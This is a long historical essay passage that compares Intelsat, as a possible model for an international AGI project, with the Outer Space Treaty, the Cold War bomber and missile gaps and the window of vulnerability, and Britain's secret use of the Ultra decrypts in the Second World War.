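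The United States kept most of the business. COMARA (2025) reports that Intelsat bought satellites from American manufacturers such as Hughes Aircraft, TRW and Ford Aerospace from the late 1960s through the 1980s. Europeans still depended on American rockets. When France and Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie satellites in 1974 and 1975, the United States agreed only on condition that the two countries not use them to compete commercially with Intelsat.

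Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Intersputnik, the rival system the Soviet Union set up in 1971, stayed small. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001. By then it had outlasted American control by almost thirty years. American industry remained strong throughout, however, so Intelsat's survival does not show what happens to such an organisation when its founder falls behind.

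### Intelsat as a model for governing AI

MacAskill and Hadshar, of Forethought, argue that Intelsat is a promising model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The United States could keep primary control through weighted votes while giving allies a real say in important decisions. A small group could start quickly under an interim agreement, as Intelsat's founders did within two years of the 1962 Act. They also think that such a project could steer the technology towards safer uses, much as the American government steered satellites away from AT&T's design.

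MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge several differences between communications satellites and AGI. AGI would have far more important military uses, so the United States might be less willing to share it. Governments paid for much of the early work on satellites and controlled the rockets, while private companies lead in AI. The United States also depends on allies for AI chips and the machines that make them, which would strengthen the allies' position but could slow negotiations. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that an international AGI project is desirable.

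The interim agreement may be the hardest part of Intelsat to copy. Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected to be stronger by 1969 and lost little by waiting. If the leading country's advantage in AI grew during the interim period, its partners might have nothing left to bargain with. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States would then have less reason to trade later influence for early control. Intelsat is also weak evidence about managing a rivalry, because the Soviet Union never joined during the Cold War and the armed forces built their own satellite systems.

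MacAskill nevertheless drew heavily on Intelsat in a more detailed proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). The proposal would give one international project a monopoly on developing AGI and try to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* instead favours private companies with shareholders in many countries, working within government rules. It presents this as more practical than copying Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon.

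### The Outer Space Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature in January 1967. It allows all countries to explore and use space freely, which gave the precedent set by Sputnik a basis in treaty law. No country may claim territory in space, put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, or build military bases on the Moon. The treaty does not prohibit spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit or missiles that pass through space on the way to a target.

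One argument is that the treaty was possible because neither superpower had yet won a lasting military lead in orbit. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. In 1967 both countries could make the same promise at the same time without dismantling anything. This fits Zaidi and Dafoe's view that equal forces would have made it easier to find fair terms for atomic energy.

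But the promise required both countries to give up little. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and it is more expensive and harder to control than a missile in a silo. Both countries went on building large numbers of ground-based missiles. The Soviet Union also tested a missile that would send its warhead partway around the Earth so that it could approach the United States from the south. In November 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said that this did not violate the treaty, because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit.

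## Windows that were misjudged: the bomber gap, the missile gap and the window of vulnerability

Between 1955 and 1983 the United States had three scares about a Soviet lead in nuclear forces, known as the bomber gap, the missile gap and the window of vulnerability. Each time, officials and politicians overestimated the number or quality of Soviet weapons and predicted several years in which the Soviet Union could attack or intimidate the United States. The missile gap scare followed the launch of Sputnik, which convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles as well as in space.

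### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet Union showed its new heavy bomber, which NATO called the Bison, at an air display in Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft seem to have flown past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations, so there appeared to be at least 20. Analysts assumed that an air force able to fly 20 probably owned about 40, since some aircraft are always under repair. The ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) calls the display a classic case of "deterrence on the cheap".

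The American intelligence agencies set out their agreed judgments in National Intelligence Estimates. In 1954 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by the middle of 1959. In March 1956 they raised this to 400 Bison jet bombers and added 300 Bears, which were propeller-driven heavy bombers. They thought about 640 Soviet bombers might reach their targets in a first attack on the United States in 1959.

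The agencies had little evidence about Soviet factories, so they reasoned mainly that Soviet leaders should want a way to destroy American nuclear forces before missiles were ready to do it. They admitted that the Soviet Union might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, and it did. It built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. The United States had 600 heavy bombers by 1961, so the bomber gap was in its favour.

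The U-2, which flew above 65,000 feet, revealed the error. It first crossed Soviet territory on 4 July 1956, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons. Flights that month photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them.

President Eisenhower could now refuse Air Force requests for extra B-52 bombers, but he could not tell Congress why. When the CIA lowered its figures in November without naming its source, some members of Congress suspected the White House of understating the threat to save money. Secrecy probably also slowed the correction within the government, because many analysts lacked the clearance to see U-2 photographs. The official projections were not close to accurate until 1958.

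### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and Khrushchev soon claimed to have many of them. In November 1959 he said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads. American officials took the claim seriously because Soviet engineers had been launching at least one missile a week since early autumn.

Khrushchev was bluffing. His only ICBM was the R-7, the rocket that had launched Sputnik. It was enormous, took hours to fuel and needed a railway to supply it. The Soviet Union built a few launch pads for it and put most of its effort into smaller missiles that would not be ready until about 1962.

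John F. Kennedy took up the issue before he ran for president. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* (Kennedy, 1958), he borrowed the word "gap" from General James Gavin and expected the most critical years to be 1960 to 1964. He accepted that the United States would still have enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union, but doubted that enough of them would survive a Soviet first strike.

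The intelligence agencies disagreed about how large the Soviet force would be. The 1960 forecasts in the table come from a CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later figures come from the September 1961 estimate, published in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Source and date | ICBMs ready to launch, mid-1961 | ICBMs ready to launch, mid-1963 |
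|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Agreed estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 (as of September) | 75 to 125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs, gave the highest figures, just as it had predicted the earliest date for a Soviet atomic bomb. The Army's and Navy's figures were also far too high. As far as is now known, the Soviet Union had only four R-7 launch pads at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and two at its Tyuratam test range.

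### Looking for the missiles

Hyland (1959), writing for a panel that advised the director of the CIA, called high-altitude photography the only reliable way to find Soviet missile sites. The panel recommended more flights over Soviet railway lines, because the R-7 missile was too big to move far from a railway.

Eisenhower allowed few U-2 flights. He was due to meet Khrushchev in Paris in May 1960, and told his advisers in February that if the Soviets captured a U-2, they could display it in Moscow and ruin his effectiveness at the summit. A flight in February found no missile sites, but the Air Force still thought that the Soviet Union might have deployed 100 missiles, while the Army, Navy and CIA doubted that it had deployed any.

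On 1 May a Soviet anti-aircraft missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, had been on his way to Yur'ya and Plesetsk, where the CIA suspected there were missile sites. It was right about both, and photographs of Plesetsk would have shown how small the deployment was. Khrushchev put the wreckage on display, the Paris summit collapsed, and the United States stopped flying over the Soviet Union.

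Satellites completed the search for Soviet ICBMs. Corona, a secret American satellite programme, returned its first film from orbit in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. They had also learned from the test range what a launch site looked like.

The agencies had put Soviet strength in mid-1961 at 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. A briefing that summer, published by the Office of the Historian, described this as probably too high and noted that opinion ranged from "a few" to 125. The estimate of 21 September reduced the figure to between 10 and 25. It also confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The analysts still expected the ICBM force to grow quickly once the new missiles were ready.

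Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters early in 1961 that there was no missile gap, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on it. That autumn the administration decided to publicise American superiority. On 21 October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told a business audience that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". Time's *Our Real Strength* quotes the speech at length. Gilpatric later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the administration had wanted to reassure its allies and show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak after the failed invasion of Cuba that April. In another interview, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), he also linked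 the speech to the dispute over access to Berlin.

### The American advantage behind the missile gap

Fears of a missile gap had concealed an American lead, and some officials wondered whether to use that lead. In July 1961, military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for a nuclear attack, according to a record of the meeting published in The American Prospect (1994). Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently believed that by late 1963 the United States might be far enough ahead in missiles for a successful first strike. In September 1961, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a White House memorandum, said the existing war plan might be unsuitable for the Berlin crisis because it was essentially a plan for responding to a Soviet attack.

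Kennedy did not order an attack. The American lead was real, but it did not make a first strike safe. Corona had not covered all of the Soviet Union. The Soviets also had bombers and missile-carrying submarines, and their medium-range missiles could have destroyed much of Western Europe.

Khrushchev's bluff gained him little that lasted. It may have made Western governments more cautious for a few years, but it also helped Kennedy win support for more missiles, and it lost its value once the United States could count the launch pads. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba to protect it from invasion, and probably also to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. He had large numbers of these shorter-range missiles, and they could reach American cities from Cuba.

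### The window of vulnerability

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, and in 1974 it began to deploy missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads. In *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, written for the RAND research organisation, Lambeth (1975) judged that the Soviet Union appeared close to being able to disarm the Minuteman force. The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its main ICBMs, in underground silos.

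Paul Nitze, NSC-68's main author, turned this concern into a theory of Soviet blackmail. His 1976 articles compared what each side would have left after a first exchange, measured in throw weight, the load its missiles could carry. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) traces how the argument developed. In this argument, the Soviet Union would fire part of its force at American silos. By one common estimate, 210 of its 1,400 missiles would be enough, since with ten warheads each they could aim about two at every silo. The American president would then have lost the only weapons suited to destroying Soviet silos quickly. He could still attack Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return, so he might not retaliate at all.

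On this view, the Soviet Union could take greater risks in a crisis without firing anything, because both sides would know how the exchange would end. The danger would last from the early 1980s until the United States deployed new missiles later in the decade. *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, a 1981 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger expected five to seven perilous years. It also notes that nobody could cite a Soviet authority in support of the theory.

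In 1976 the government let a panel of outside experts known as Team B, including Nitze, examine the secret evidence and write a rival assessment. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and it disputed the official view of Soviet missile accuracy. The agencies resisted at first, but their later estimates moved towards Team B's on both points.

### How many silos would survive

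Missile accuracy is usually given as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. The lethal radius is the distance at which an explosion destroys the silo, and depends on the power of the warhead and the strength of the silo. If misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-shaped pattern, one warhead's chance of destroying a silo is

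1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, a silo's chance of surviving one warhead is one half. If the lethal radius is 300 metres and the CEP is 250 metres, the ratio is 1.2 and its square is 1.44. A silo then survives one warhead with probability 0.5^1.44, or about 0.369. It survives two with probability 0.369 × 0.369, or about 0.136, so about 136 of 1,000 silos survive. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chance of surviving one warhead rises to 0.677 and about 458 silos survive two.

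The result is so sensitive because the formula squares the ratio of lethal radius to CEP. Making a warhead eight times as powerful roughly doubles its lethal radius, which helps only as much as halving the CEP. The next table applies the same 300-metre lethal radius to the accuracies that Podvig reports from American estimates and Soviet archives. Actual lethal radii varied between warheads, so the silo numbers are only illustrative.

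| CEP | Where the figure comes from | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 m | Soviet data for most of the new missiles deployed from 1974 | 775 |
| 470 m | American estimate for those missiles in 1974 | 568 |
| 400 m | American estimate for them after Team B | 458 |
| 250 m | Middle of the American range for the improved versions deployed from 1979 | 136 |
| 220 m | Soviet data for the best missiles deployed from 1988 | 76 |

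The 400-metre row also fits the improved versions, whose accuracy Soviet planners put at 350 to 400 metres. Podvig's figures show that the agencies had overestimated Soviet accuracy even before Team B, and that Team B led them to overestimate it further. The largest error came after October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing the improved versions. American analysts seem to have mistaken these for a new generation of missiles they had expected in the early 1980s, and credited them with that generation's accuracy.

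In 1978 the agencies projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 Minuteman silos would survive an attack with two warheads per silo. In 1981 they thought such an attack could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the silos. Podvig recalculated the results with the Soviet data and found that the Soviet Union barely reached that level in 1991. He also concludes that it never could have destroyed most of the Minuteman force, which is hard to reconcile with his figure for 1991. His evidence is much stronger for the years around 1980, when the window was supposed to open.

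The Soviet test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres. In a real attack the missiles would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000, so they would probably have been less accurate. The formula also assumes that every missile works. If one in five fails, and the two warheads aimed at each silo come from different missiles, the number of surviving silos in the 250-metre case rises from 136 to about 245. The first explosion might also destroy or deflect the second warhead, and nobody had tested an attack of this kind.

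### What the calculation left out

Even if the calculation was right about the silos, it covered only one part of the American force. Submarines at sea were safe from a missile attack on land, and some bombers could take off before the warheads arrived. In 1980 American intelligence judged that either the submarines or the bombers alone could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy by value. The 136 surviving Minutemen, with about two warheads each, could also have delivered nearly 300 warheads.

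The United States might also have launched its missiles before the Soviet warheads landed, since an ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive. Relying on this would have been dangerous, because American warning computers falsely reported attacks in November 1979 and June 1980. But Soviet planners could not have counted on the missiles still being in their silos.

Nitze's supporters replied that the submarines and bombers could not replace the lost ICBMs. Most submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, and bombers took hours to reach them. These limits explain why a president might have wanted other options, but not why a Soviet leader would have trusted him to do nothing. About 2,000 nuclear explosions on American soil would probably have killed millions of people through fallout, and the Soviet leader would have risked his own country's destruction if the president retaliated.

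In 1983 a commission appointed by President Reagan and led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. An attacker would have had trouble hitting both the silos and the bomber bases by surprise. Missiles from submarines near the American coast could reach the bases within minutes but could not destroy silos, while ICBMs launched at the same time would arrive much later. If the attacker delayed the submarine missiles so that they landed with the ICBMs, the bombers would have time to escape. The commission nevertheless recommended a new missile, the MX, to be placed in existing Minuteman silos, which were supposed to be indefensible.

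In 1985 the agencies concluded that the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles, was less accurate than they had thought. They raised their estimate of its circular error probable (CEP) from about 220 metres to about 390, close to what Soviet engineers had measured.

### In defence of the pessimists

The Soviet Union was a closed country, so analysts had to judge its forces from parades, test flights and a few photographs. They could not just wait for better evidence, because a new American missile took years to develop and would have arrived too late if the threat was real. An underestimate might have tempted the Soviet Union to attack, while an overestimate seemed mainly to waste money. It was therefore reasonable to insure against the worst case, but less reasonable to present it as the most likely one.

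The agencies had also underestimated the Soviet Union. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that in the 1960s they failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. According to Podvig's archival figures, the Soviet Union had about half a dozen launch pads in 1961 and more than 1,250 ICBMs in 1970. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter used such errors to attack the belief that Americans always exaggerated the threat and that the Soviet Union merely reacted. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes the historian Michael Howard's view that Wohlstetter demolished this thesis.

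Wohlstetter's criticism is a good reason not to treat the three false windows as typical of American forecasts. But forecasts that were too low in the 1960s do not make those of the late 1970s more accurate. In 1974 official projections of Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s ranged from 7,000 to 14,000, while Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500.

Soviet missiles did eventually become very accurate, so the pessimists were partly wrong about timing. They were probably also wrong about the purpose of the build-up. Podvig's documents show a large effort to protect missiles from the effects of nuclear explosions, put them on trucks and trains, and build systems for ordering retaliation under attack. These measures do not prove peaceful intentions, because many of them would also have helped a country planning to strike first and survive the reply. The Soviet Union also abandoned a guided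 warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. This is better evidence, because a country trying to destroy silos would have had good reason to keep the warhead.

In *In Search of Superiority*, Njolstad (1994) defends the American build-up of the 1980s on different grounds, arguing that it probably hastened the end of the Cold War, though he admits that the effect is hard to estimate. Podvig finds that Soviet military programmes continued mainly through their own inertia, which suggests that they neither grew nor shrank much in response to American spending.

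### What the false windows cost

The missile gap helped justify a rapid expansion of American forces, which continued after the government knew there was no gap. Gilpatric announced faster deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and more production capacity for Minuteman missiles in the same speech in which he described American superiority. The spending on submarines was worthwhile because they were hard to find, which made a surprise attack less attractive. But the Soviet Union then built ICBMs to match the American ones. The mistaken belief in a gap in 1960 may therefore have contributed to the Soviet force that alarmed Nitze in the 1970s.

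The window of vulnerability gave opponents of the 1979 SALT II arms control treaty one of their main arguments, since the treaty left the Soviet Union with its advantage in throw weight. The Senate never ratified the treaty. The scare also helped win support for the MX, for the more accurate Trident II submarine missile, and for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. The United States would probably have bought some new missiles anyway, so not all of this spending should be attributed to the bad estimate.

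The new weapons, deployed in response to a Soviet first-strike capability that did not exist, made Soviet missiles less safe and moved the United States closer to having a first-strike capability itself. In 1978 American intelligence thought that about 650 of the 1,400 Soviet missiles in silos could survive an American first strike. Podvig puts the number at only about 300 in 1979, and it fell as the United States deployed more accurate missiles. In 1985 about 40 per cent of Soviet silos could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch, while American analysts had estimated that Soviet silos could withstand 5,000 or more.

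Soviet officers already feared an American attack. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the high command saw in satellite photographs that American ICBM silos had relatively little protection and stood close together, and concluded that the missiles were for striking first. Nitze thought the same exposed silos invited a Soviet attack. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, finds that neither government ever firmly accepted that both countries would remain vulnerable, and that each kept looking for a way out. Measures that one side took to escape its vulnerability could therefore look to the other like preparations for war.

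How close these fears came to causing a war is less certain. Popular accounts claim that in November 1983 Soviet leaders mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, for preparations for a nuclear attack and considered striking first. Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. The effect on Soviet weapons is clearer. In 1985 the Soviet Union began deploying the Topol, a truck-mounted ICBM, because it could no longer rely on hardened silos to protect its missiles.

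## Using the Ultra secret without revealing it

Khrushchev's missile bluff relied on Americans believing in an advantage that the Soviet Union did not have. In the Second World War, Britain had a real advantage, which it would lose if Germany discovered it. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, were reading German military radio messages enciphered with a machine called Enigma. This intelligence later became commonly known as Ultra, after a British security label for it.

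The Allies had to act on the decrypts to benefit from them, but every successful ambush gave Germany a reason to change its ciphers, which could have ended the advantage. Bletchley broke the main German air force key in May 1940, as Gilbert recounts in *Churchill and Intelligence* (2010), and began reading naval messages in spring 1941 with the help of captured documents. Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, dates Ultra's first useful contributions to that spring in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992).

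### Hiding the source

The simplest way to protect Ultra was to tell very few people about it. In October 1940 Churchill complained about the "vast congregation" of officials who saw the decrypts, and within three weeks the government cut the list to 31. A year later he asked why headquarters in the desert needed to know about German fuel ships, since the commanders-in-chief could "give orders without giving reasons".

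According to Macfilos' *Ultra secret sensationalist nonsense* (2021), commanders in the field received Ultra through special liaison units that the intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham had set up. These small teams worked at each headquarters entitled to the material and showed it only to officers on an approved list. Wartime regulations published by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, allowed people to send Ultra, or even mention it, only through approved staff, channels and ciphers.

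The Allies also gave the enemy other explanations for what they knew. Churchill called the source "Boniface", as if it were a secret agent. Before attacking a convoy they had located through decrypts, the British would send a reconnaissance aircraft for the ships' crews to see. In the Atlantic the usual cover was direction-finding, which locates a radio transmitter by comparing bearings from several listening stations.

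These precautions could make the intelligence harder to use. In May 1941 Bletchley decrypted the German plan for an airborne attack on Crete. Gilbert writes that the Secret Intelligence Service told the island's commander, General Bernard Freyberg, not to act on it without a second source, and that this kept him from concentrating his defences at Maleme airfield. Other historians think Freyberg misread the decrypts and worried too much about a landing from the sea. The Germans took Crete, but Hinsley credits Ultra with their heavy losses.

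### Steering convoys away from U-boats

Admiral Karl Dönitz commanded Germany's U-boats by radio from shore. He placed them in long patrol lines across the Atlantic, and when one found a convoy, he called the others to attack. If Bletchley decrypted his orders in time, the British Admiralty could route convoys around the lines.

In *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977), the German naval historian Jürgen Rohwer describes what happened to convoy SC 48 in October 1941. Bletchley decrypted a three-day-old order and found that U-boats were heading for a point exactly on the convoy's route. The Admiralty diverted the convoy several times. It had almost passed the end of the new patrol line when a U-boat on its way there met it by chance. Over the next two days U-boats sank nine ships and torpedoed an American destroyer.

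Rerouting was nevertheless the safest way to use Ultra, because a U-boat crew that met no convoy learned little, and convoys also changed course to avoid ice and storms. The US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, in *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1952), found that all but one of the convoys between North America and Britain from December 1942 to May 1943 had changed route at least once. The group had access to secret records but could not attribute a single diversion to decrypts alone. In January 1943 Dönitz noticed that his U-boats were failing to find convoys, but he concluded that the Allies had given up their usual routes, which he thought was to be expected.

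### Attacks on supply ships to North Africa

Sinking ships was riskier, since the enemy would want to know how the attackers had found them. In June 1941 Bletchley broke an Italian cipher that gave details of ships supplying General Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa. British attacks on these ships helped to stop Rommel's advance that autumn, when the share of ships sunk rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In October 1942, just before and during the battle of El Alamein, the British sank 45 per cent of the cargo. Hinsley thinks that these losses severely limited Rommel's movements, but that Britain's superiority of about five to one in tanks and aircraft mattered more in the battle itself.

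The British came close to exposing the source in March 1943. They learned from decrypts that four merchant ships and a tanker were about to sail for Tunisia with cargo that the German commander called decisive. British forces sank the tanker and two of the merchant ships, but the planners had not arranged enough sightings to explain the attack. Two days after the first ships were due to sail, Bletchley decrypted a message in which the German air force blamed a breach of security. Churchill threatened to withhold Enigma material unless commanders used it "only on great occasions or when thoroughly camouflaged".

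### The dispute over the U-boat tankers

A few large submarines carried fuel for the others, which let ordinary U-boats stay at sea for weeks longer. In spring 1943 the Allies learned from decrypts where several of these tankers would meet other U-boats, but did not attack. The US Navy wanted to, but Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, refused because he feared the Germans would guess how the Allies had found such remote places. According to an account on Weapons and Warfare, he warned that losing Ultra could raise shipping losses by "anything from 50 to 100%". His caution probably did only modest immediate harm, because most of the meetings were beyond the range of land-based aircraft and warships had to stay near the convoys.

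In late May Dönitz withdrew most of his U-boats from the North Atlantic, so losing Ultra would do less immediate harm. The Americans had also begun to send out small aircraft carriers, whose planes could plausibly have found a tanker on a routine patrol. In June planes from the carrier *Bogue* sank U-118, a minelayer serving as a tanker, and the British dropped their objection. By October the Admiralty was itself asking the US Navy to attack a refuelling point.

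The benefit is hard to measure. The Operations Evaluation Group found that a U-boat in the mid-Atlantic that summer had about a 2 per cent chance per day of being sunk if the Allies had recently decrypted its position, and a 0.6 per cent chance otherwise. But the first figure is based on only five sinkings. Chris Intel Corner's *WWII Myths* (2012) quotes the historian Clay Blair, who used the same study to argue that decrypts helped to sink only two of the nine U-boat tankers lost that summer. His count may be too low, since the Allies had learned from earlier decrypts where tankers usually met other U-boats and which radio operators served on them.

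Kenneth Knowles, who tracked U-boats for the US Navy, recalled an attack in the South Atlantic for which the only cover story was a doubtful sighting and a partial radio bearing. His British counterpart, Rodger Winn, signalled to him, "Too true to be good". A U-boat commander who survived questioned the security of German communications, but his superiors trusted the cipher. Knowles thought the Americans were more daring with Ultra, and admitted that the British had more to lose.

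### The Coventry story

According to a well-known story, Churchill knew that German bombers would attack Coventry on 14 November 1940 and left the city undefended to protect Ultra. The raid killed 507 civilians, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the story to books by Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson.

Bletchley had decrypted a message about an operation called Moonlight Sonata, but it did not give a date or name a target. It contained the code word "Korn", which meant Coventry, though analysts did not yet know that. On the afternoon of the raid, Churchill was on his way to the country when he read a report predicting an attack on London, so he turned back. The Royal Air Force found that afternoon that German navigation beams crossed over Coventry and tried to jam them, but used the wrong settings. The Week's *History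 detective* also rejects the story that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect Ultra, although its writer had heard it from senior intelligence officials.

### Why the Germans kept trusting Enigma

The Germans suspected a leak. Two inquiries into U-boat communications considered whether the Allies were reading Enigma, but concluded that spies or accidents were more likely. The navy's head of communications security again judged the cipher secure in early 1943, according to The History of the Twentieth Century's *No Option But to Fight On* (2025).

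German experts had technical reasons for this confidence. The naval machine had more than 100 trillion possible settings, and they thought that finding the right one would take too long to be useful. They did not know about the bombes, the electromechanical machines that Bletchley used to test settings quickly. They also assumed that captured documents would help the British only until the printed settings expired. Radar, aircraft patrols and direction-finding could explain many Allied successes. The officers who judged the cipher were also responsible for its security, which gave them a reason to prefer other explanations.

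The Germans kept improving Enigma even after concluding that it was secure. As a precaution, Dönitz gave his Atlantic U-boats a version with a fourth rotor on 1 February 1942. Suspicion alone thus did the Allies serious damage, because Bletchley could not read the new version for more than ten months.

The Germans lost a similar advantage in June 1943. They had been reading many of the messages that gave Allied convoy routes. The Allies suspected this, and confirmed it when they decrypted a message to U-boats that referred to the results of German codebreaking. They then replaced the cipher.

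### What the 1942 blackout cost

The loss of the U-boat cipher made little difference at first. Until July 1942 most U-boats hunted alone off the American coast and needed few orders, and the heavy shipping losses there were largely due to poor American defences. The effect was greater once the U-boats returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes. Rohwer calculated how many convoys they intercepted in each period.

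| Period | Allied reading of U-boat messages | Convoys intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | Almost immediate | 4% |
| September to December 1941 | Short delays | 18% |
| July to December 1942 | None | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often immediate | 20% |

Only slightly more U-boats operated on these routes in the second half of 1942 than a year earlier, so their number explains little of the increase. Bletchley broke the new cipher in December with codebooks that British sailors had taken from the sinking U-559. In January the U-boats found fewer convoys, even though there were more U-boats and German codebreakers were supplying them with better information.

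The Operations Evaluation Group adjusted for the number of U-boats and found a smaller effect. When the Allies were reading the cipher promptly in late 1943 and early 1944, each U-boat found convoys about two thirds as often as during the blackout. It sank ships about a sixth as often, but better Allied escorts and the end of German codebreaking also contributed to that drop. Ultra also became less useful for rerouting as the U-boat fleet grew. Hinsley writes that in March 1943 there were too many U-boats for convoys to avoid.

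### When to act on a secret

One can write the Admiralty's problem as a simple rule. Act on a message if

G > Δp × V

where G is the gain from acting, Δp is how much the action raises the chance that the enemy changes the cipher, and V is the value of the future intelligence that would then be lost. V depends on how much the source is worth each month and how long its owner would be without it.

Suppose that sinking a tanker saves 12 merchant ships, that Ultra saves 20 ships a month, and that Bletchley would need ten months to break the cipher again if the Germans changed it. An attack without cover raises the chance of a change by 10 percentage points, but by only 3 with a reconnaissance flight as cover. These numbers are invented, but 20 ships a month is within the range of Pound's warning if one applies it to the 34 British ships that Gilbert says were sunk in April 1943. U-boats sank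 11 in June, so by then the same warning would imply roughly 6 to 11 a month, and the table uses 8.

| Situation | Value at risk (V) | Expected loss (Δp × V) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943, no cover | 20 × 10 = 200 ships | 20 ships | Wait |
| April 1943, with cover | 20 × 10 = 200 ships | 6 ships | Attack |
| June 1943, no cover | 8 × 10 = 80 ships | 8 ships | Attack |
| Two months before the end of the war, no cover | 20 × 2 = 40 ships | 4 ships | Attack |

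On these numbers, Pound could have been right both to refuse in April and to agree in June. As the last row shows, the rule favours bolder action as the war nears its end, because a blackout can deprive the Allies of intelligence only for the months of fighting that remain. With 20 ships a month at stake, an attack without cover becomes worthwhile once less than six months remain.

Nobody knew when the war would end, and Germany was developing faster U-boats, which could have made Ultra more valuable in 1945 than in 1944. Small risks also add up. If each of 20 attacks carries an independent 3 per cent risk of exposing the source, the chance that at least one will expose it is about 46 per cent. The officer who ordered an attack got the credit for it, but every Allied command would suffer if the intelligence stopped, so it made sense for Churchill and the Admiralty to impose common rules.

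### How much Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley argues that Ultra shortened the war by keeping Rommel out of Egypt in 1942 and by reducing losses to U-boats. He cites a calculation that rerouting saved about 350 ships in the second half of 1941 alone. If Egypt had fallen, the Allies would have needed at least another year to conquer North Africa. With heavier shipping losses too, they might have had to postpone the invasion of Normandy from 1944 to 1946. He rejects the claim that Ultra won the war, because Britain and the Soviet Union had survived the first German attacks with little or no help from it.

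Elsewhere Hinsley was more cautious. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* reports that he thought the war would certainly have lasted one year longer without Ultra, and perhaps two. Rohwer wrote only that the defeat of the U-boats would have come months later, "perhaps many months".

The two-year estimate is a better guess about the invasion than about the end of the war. The Soviet army might have defeated Germany without a landing in France, and the United States had atomic bombs by August 1945. Hinsley acknowledged that he could not say what would have happened in either case. The Allies might also have made up for the lack of Ultra by moving ships from the Pacific or putting long-range aircraft over the Atlantic sooner. There is strong evidence that Ultra saved ships and supplies, but any estimate of how much it sped up the invasion or the end of the war depends on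 what leaders would have decided without it.

### Disclosure in 1974

Britain kept the secret for almost thirty years after the war, partly because other governments still used similar cipher machines. During that time, historians described the results of Ultra without being able to mention it. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, published an account in 1973, and Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* followed in 1974. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* credits these two with starting the flood of revelations. Many veterans who had kept silent were angry. Patrick Beesly, who had helped track U-boats at the Admiralty, complained that such books made it seem as if codebreakers had won the war almost by themselves.

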